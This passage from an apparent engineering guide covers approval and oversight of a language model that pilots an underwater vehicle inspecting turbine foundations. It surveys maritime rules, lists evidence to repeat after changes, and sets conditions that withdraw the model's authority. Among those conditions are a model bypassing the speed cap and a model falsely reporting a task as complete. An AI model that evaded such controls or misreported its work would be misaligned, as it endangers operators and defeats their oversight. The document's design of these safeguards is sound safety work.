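The IMO's code covers cargo ships under the main international convention on ship safety. The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) gives the threshold as 500 gross tonnage. A BlueROV2 is far smaller and is not a surface ship. The IMO expects a mandatory version to enter into force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026), but it would be based on the present code, so there is no reason to expect it to include ROVs.

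DNV's rules apply more directly to underwater vehicles. GlobalSpec's *Part 5 Types of UWT systems* lists a chapter on the construction of ROVs, including their operating and monitoring systems. According to the GlobalSpec entry for AUVs, DNV sets special conditions case by case for an AUV that connects to a supply line at the work site and then operates as an ROV. DNV also has guidance on autonomy, but wrote it for ships and considers the field too immature for detailed rules on every design. Marine Technology News' *ClassNK Offers Guidelines for ROV/AUVs* (2021) reported that the Japanese classification society ClassNK published guidelines for ROVs and AUVs that year, when no international standard existed.

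None of these rules appears to set a minimum clearance, a number of test runs or an acceptable failure rate for a language model that commands an underwater vehicle. The developer has to propose these figures, and the site's owner, the insurer and the boat's operator have to decide whether to accept them.

### Keeping the approval valid

An approval covers the system the team tested, at the site where they tested it. The safety case makes changes easier to manage because it shows which evidence depends on the changed part.

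| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New language model or prompt | Success rates, refusals and response times | Saved failures, new random scenarios, then shadow dives |
| New function for the model to call | That every command passes through the cap | The check of permissions and the attempts to bypass the cap |
| New autopilot or speed-cap software | Nearly all the evidence for containment | Stopping tests and runs with the worst possible commands |
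| New site | Sonar accuracy, current limits and the map | The hazard analysis, range checks at the new structure, then shadow dives |

The IMO's code does not apply here, but it is a useful model. It calls for an additional survey after software updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. If the assumptions behind an approval change, the operator should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. A certificate also lapses if the owner misses a survey. A turbine owner could similarly let the approval expire after a year or 50 dives, whichever comes first.

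Under the Machinery Regulation, the risk assessment should address software updates that the manufacturer foresees when it sells or first uses the machine. A manufacturer that expects to replace the language model every few months should therefore describe those replacements in advance, along with the tests that each new model must pass. An update outside that plan is more likely to count as a substantial modification.

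The new machinery requirements must also reflect the AI Act's article on reporting serious incidents. Until they apply, there may be no AI-specific reporting duty for machinery, although the usual rules on workplace and marine accidents still apply. Serious accidents should be rare, so near misses will provide most of the information. The operator could agree to send the owner a log within a day whenever the emergency switch acts, the pilot takes over near the foundation or the model wrongly reports a task as complete.

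The conditions that withdraw permission should be measurable, and the team should agree them before the first routine dive. For the turbine inspection, the language model would lose its authority to move the vehicle if:

- the true clearance falls below 1 metre, even without contact
- a command reaches the autopilot without passing through the speed cap
- the sonar differs from a known distance by more than 0.5 metres
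- the emergency switch acts while the current is within its approved limit
- the model, prompt or list of functions differs from the approved version.

Before each dive, software can check the last condition by comparing version numbers and checksums. A hosted model still needs the daily tests recommended earlier.

When one of these conditions occurs, the pilot should be able to take over at once and continue by hand if the vehicle itself is sound. The language model can go back to shadow operation. After the team has found the cause and corrected the part of the safety case that proved wrong, someone who did not build the system should decide when to restore the model's authority.
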